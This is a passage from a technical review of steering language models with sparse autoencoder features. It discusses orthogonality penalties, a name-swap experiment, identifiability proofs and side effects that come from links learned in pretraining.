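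As in *Superposition Without Interference?*, the theory assumes that the model reads each feature along the direction in which the feature writes. Adding $\alpha$ to feature $l$ then changes the reading of feature $j$ by

$$\alpha\, d_j\cdot d_l .$$

With an $\alpha$ of 200, a cosine of 0.1 changes the reading by 20, and a cosine of 0.01 changes it by 2. When several features change at once, the researchers add up their contributions to each reading and define the total interference as the sum of the absolute values of these totals. Their conclusion that interference grows with the overlap between any two features is true when only one feature changes, but positive and negative overlaps can cancel when several change.

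To test interventions, Miller and colleagues found 12 features that correspond to men's first names and chose 30 word problems about men. In each problem, they inserted one of the 12 names, set its feature to zero and turned on the feature for another name. The model should then solve the problem while using the new name. All combinations of names and problems give $12\times 11\times 30 = 3{,}960$ examples.

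The model used the new name in about 60.1 percent of cases without a penalty and in 70.9 percent with the strictest of the three penalties tested. The old name almost never appeared under any setting. The share of problems the model solved after the swap didn't differ significantly between penalties. In one example, the researchers replaced the feature for "Jerry" with one that responds to words beginning with "aqua". The model then wrote about Aquaman and still calculated correctly that he writes 624 pages a year.

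The orthogonality penalty improved the intended effect, but the experiment doesn't show that orthogonality makes features more selective, so it isn't evidence against the claim that selective steering needs more than orthogonality. Both checks for unwanted changes, the old name and the ability to solve the problem, gave similar results with and without the penalty. Either side effects were already rare or the checks were too coarse to detect them. For instance, all the names were male, so the test couldn't show whether changing a name also changes gender.

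The researchers also fine-tuned the language model around a fixed decoder, so its later layers could learn to read each feature along the direction in which the feature writes. If they did, orthogonality would guarantee selectivity. Mueller and colleagues kept their language models frozen, so orthogonal features would have had to match the directions that the later layers already read. Their doubt about orthogonality as a training goal is therefore compatible with the benefit that Miller and colleagues found. Measuring the full effect matrix for penalised and unpenalised autoencoders, once with a frozen language model and once with a fine-tuned one, could separate the two explanations.

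One drawback of the penalty was that, at a strength of $10^{-3}$, the autoencoder used fewer than half as many features as it did without a penalty. In preliminary experiments on Wikipedia text, the model also wrote related but factually incorrect statements, while a model fine-tuned on the same text without an autoencoder did not. The researchers suspect that general text contains more concepts than the autoencoder has features, so these errors may come from the overall design rather than the penalty.

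This autoencoder has so many features that the root-mean-square cosine between them can't be lower than 0.0205, and random directions already have about 0.0208. The penalty can therefore remove strong overlaps between particular features, but it can't make the features as a whole much more orthogonal than random directions.

Miller and colleagues also hope that less overlap will make the features unique. They use a classical theorem about rebuilding an activation from at most $K$ known directions. If $\mu$ is the largest absolute cosine between any two directions, there is at most one way to do so as long as

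$$K < \frac12\Big(1 + \frac1\mu\Big).$$

The autoencoder uses 20 features at a time, so the theorem requires $\mu$ to be below $1/39$, or about 0.026. The root-mean-square cosine is at least 0.0205, so no pair could be much more similar than average under this limit. The theorem also guarantees only that the feature values are unique once the directions are known, not that each direction corresponds to one concept.

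### Features that are mixtures of concepts

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations perfectly even if its features are the sum and the difference of two concepts. Steering with the "sum" feature then changes both concepts. Sparsity is meant to prevent this mixing, but there is no general proof that it does so in ordinary sparse autoencoders.

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a sparse autoencoder identifies concepts if it learns from differences between texts. One example compares descriptions of a pretty, pink, matte frame and an ugly, grey, metallic one. Both objects are round frames, so shape and object type cancel out and only three of the five concepts differ.

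In their theory, an activation is a linear function of the concepts in a text, $h = Ac$. The difference between two activations is then

$$\delta h = A\,\delta c = A_V\,\delta c_V ,$$

where $V$ is the set of concepts that ever differ within a pair and $A_V$ contains their directions. A language model may represent far more concepts than an activation has entries, and no linear encoder could recover them all. By using differences, the method only has to recover the concepts in $V$.

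The proof first shows that accurate reconstruction alone determines the concept changes up to an invertible linear mixture, so the decoder learns $A_V L$ for some unknown matrix $L$. Steering with feature $k$ would then change every concept with a nonzero entry in column $k$ of $L$. The second step adds a sparsity constraint that the average number of active features can't exceed the average number of concepts that change. Any $L$ that mixes concepts would violate this constraint, so $L$ can only reorder and rescale them.

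For example, suppose that a third of the pairs differ only in concept 1, a third only in concept 2 and a third in both. Features that match the concepts have $(1 + 1 + 2)/3 \approx 1.33$ active values on average. If the features are instead the sum and difference of the concepts, both are active whenever one concept changes alone, and almost always when both change by unrelated amounts. The average is then 2, so the constraint excludes this mixture.

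The result depends on the following assumptions:

- Activations are linear in the concepts.
- The directions of the concepts in $V$ are linearly independent, so there can't be more of these concepts than entries in an activation.
- The changes are varied enough to cover all combinations of directions.
- For any two concepts in $V$, some pairs of texts differ in one but not in the other.
- The sizes of the changes vary continuously.

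The theorem still allows the concepts to be correlated, and even allows all but one of them to change in every pair. But it also assumes that the autoencoder has exactly as many features as there are concepts in $V$ and that the researchers know how many concepts change on average. In practice, Joshi and colleagues limit the sum of the absolute feature values instead of the number of active features, which is hard to optimise directly.

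The grammar data violate the assumption about continuous changes. Tense has only two values, so it can only change by a fixed amount in either direction. Suppose two concepts can each change only by $-1$ or $1$, and a mixture has their sum and difference as its features. When both concepts change, either the sum or the difference is zero, so the mixture has only one active feature. If both concepts change in a share $p$ of the pairs and only one changes in the rest, an average of $1 + p$ of the correct features are active per pair, compared with $2 - p$ for the mixture. The mixture is therefore sparser whenever $p$ is above one half. Training might still find the correct features in the grammar data, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

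If all the assumptions hold, steering with feature $k$ moves the activation as if only one concept in the text had changed. Selective steering in practice also requires the model to respond to an artificially strong change as it would to an ordinary one, and the probes not to react to the wrong concept. For example, an ordinary change in sentiment might move the positive-sentiment probe's logit by 8, while an ordinary change in science moves it by 0.3. The probe would classify almost every sentence correctly, so its accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem. Steering science five times as strongly as an ordinary change would then move the sentiment logit by 1.5, even if the science feature were perfect.

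The experiments show no clear advantage for sparse shift autoencoders, the method with the identifiability guarantee. In the revised version of the central study, their mean selectivity was 0.29 to 0.50, compared with 0.45 to 0.84 for Top-K autoencoders. The two types act on different layers, so this doesn't prove that Top-K is better, but it does suggest that a proof of identifiability under ideal conditions isn't enough to ensure high selectivity. The theory mainly predicts better recovery of concepts, which MCC measures, and sparse shift autoencoders did do well on MCC.

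Another approach builds the model's behaviour into the training goal. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues divide a model's responses into classes, such as refusing or answering a request, and look for concepts whose values must change to move the model from one class to another. They prove that their method recovers the concepts, up to order and scale, if each concept is the only difference between some pair of classes and the class logits are linear in the concepts. On artificial data with two or three concepts, the method's disentanglement scores were between 0.89 and 1.00, compared with at most 0.54 for alternatives without the behavioural constraint. Because the features depend on what changes a response, the method also addresses the gap between detecting a concept and controlling it. But the scores are based on correlations, so they don't establish that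 steering would be selective.

### Links learned in pretraining

Cross-concept effects may also arise because the language model learned to associate the concepts from its training text. In a hypothetical example from Goyal and colleagues, a model asked whether someone earns a six-figure salary relies only on the person's occupation if it is very well or very badly paid. For occupations in between, the model is more likely to answer yes if the person is a man. They note that this pattern could come from correlations in the model's training text.

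Balancing the featurizer's training data can't remove such a link. Suppose that $s$ and $p$ are the amounts of science and positive sentiment in a text, and that the model has learned to expect positive language in scientific writing. Its activation might then be

$$h = s\,d_s + (p + \kappa s)\,d_p ,$$

where $d_s$ and $d_p$ are the directions for the two concepts and $\kappa$ is the strength of the link. In balanced data, knowing $s$ says nothing about $p$. But the extra amount $\kappa s$ is still present in every scientific text, because the model adds it. A featurizer that learns what scientific texts have in common will therefore find the direction $d_s + \kappa d_p$. If $\kappa$ is 0.4, raising science by 5 along this direction also raises the expectation of positive language by 2.

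The probes might not detect this effect. A probe trained on balanced sentences has to recover $p$, the sentiment of the text itself, so it learns to subtract $\kappa$ times the amount of science. Moving along $d_s + \kappa d_p$ then leaves the probe's logit unchanged, although the model may generate more positive text. Such a simple link therefore doesn't explain the side effects that Mueller and colleagues measured with their probes. It could contribute to them if strong steering triggers the link out of proportion to its effect in ordinary text, or if the probes learned to subtract only part of it. It could also cause side effects that appear only in the generated text.

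The existing experiments can't test whether the side effect comes from pretraining, because none of them changed what the language models had learned. A direct test would train two small language models on collections of text that differ only in how science relates to sentiment. Scientific texts would usually be positive in the first collection, while science and sentiment would be unrelated in the second. Researchers could then train featurizers for both models on the same balanced sentences, steer towards science, and have people or a separate classifier judge the sentiment of the output. If only the first model's text became more positive, the side effect would come from pretraining, and researchers would have to change the language model or correct for the link while steering.
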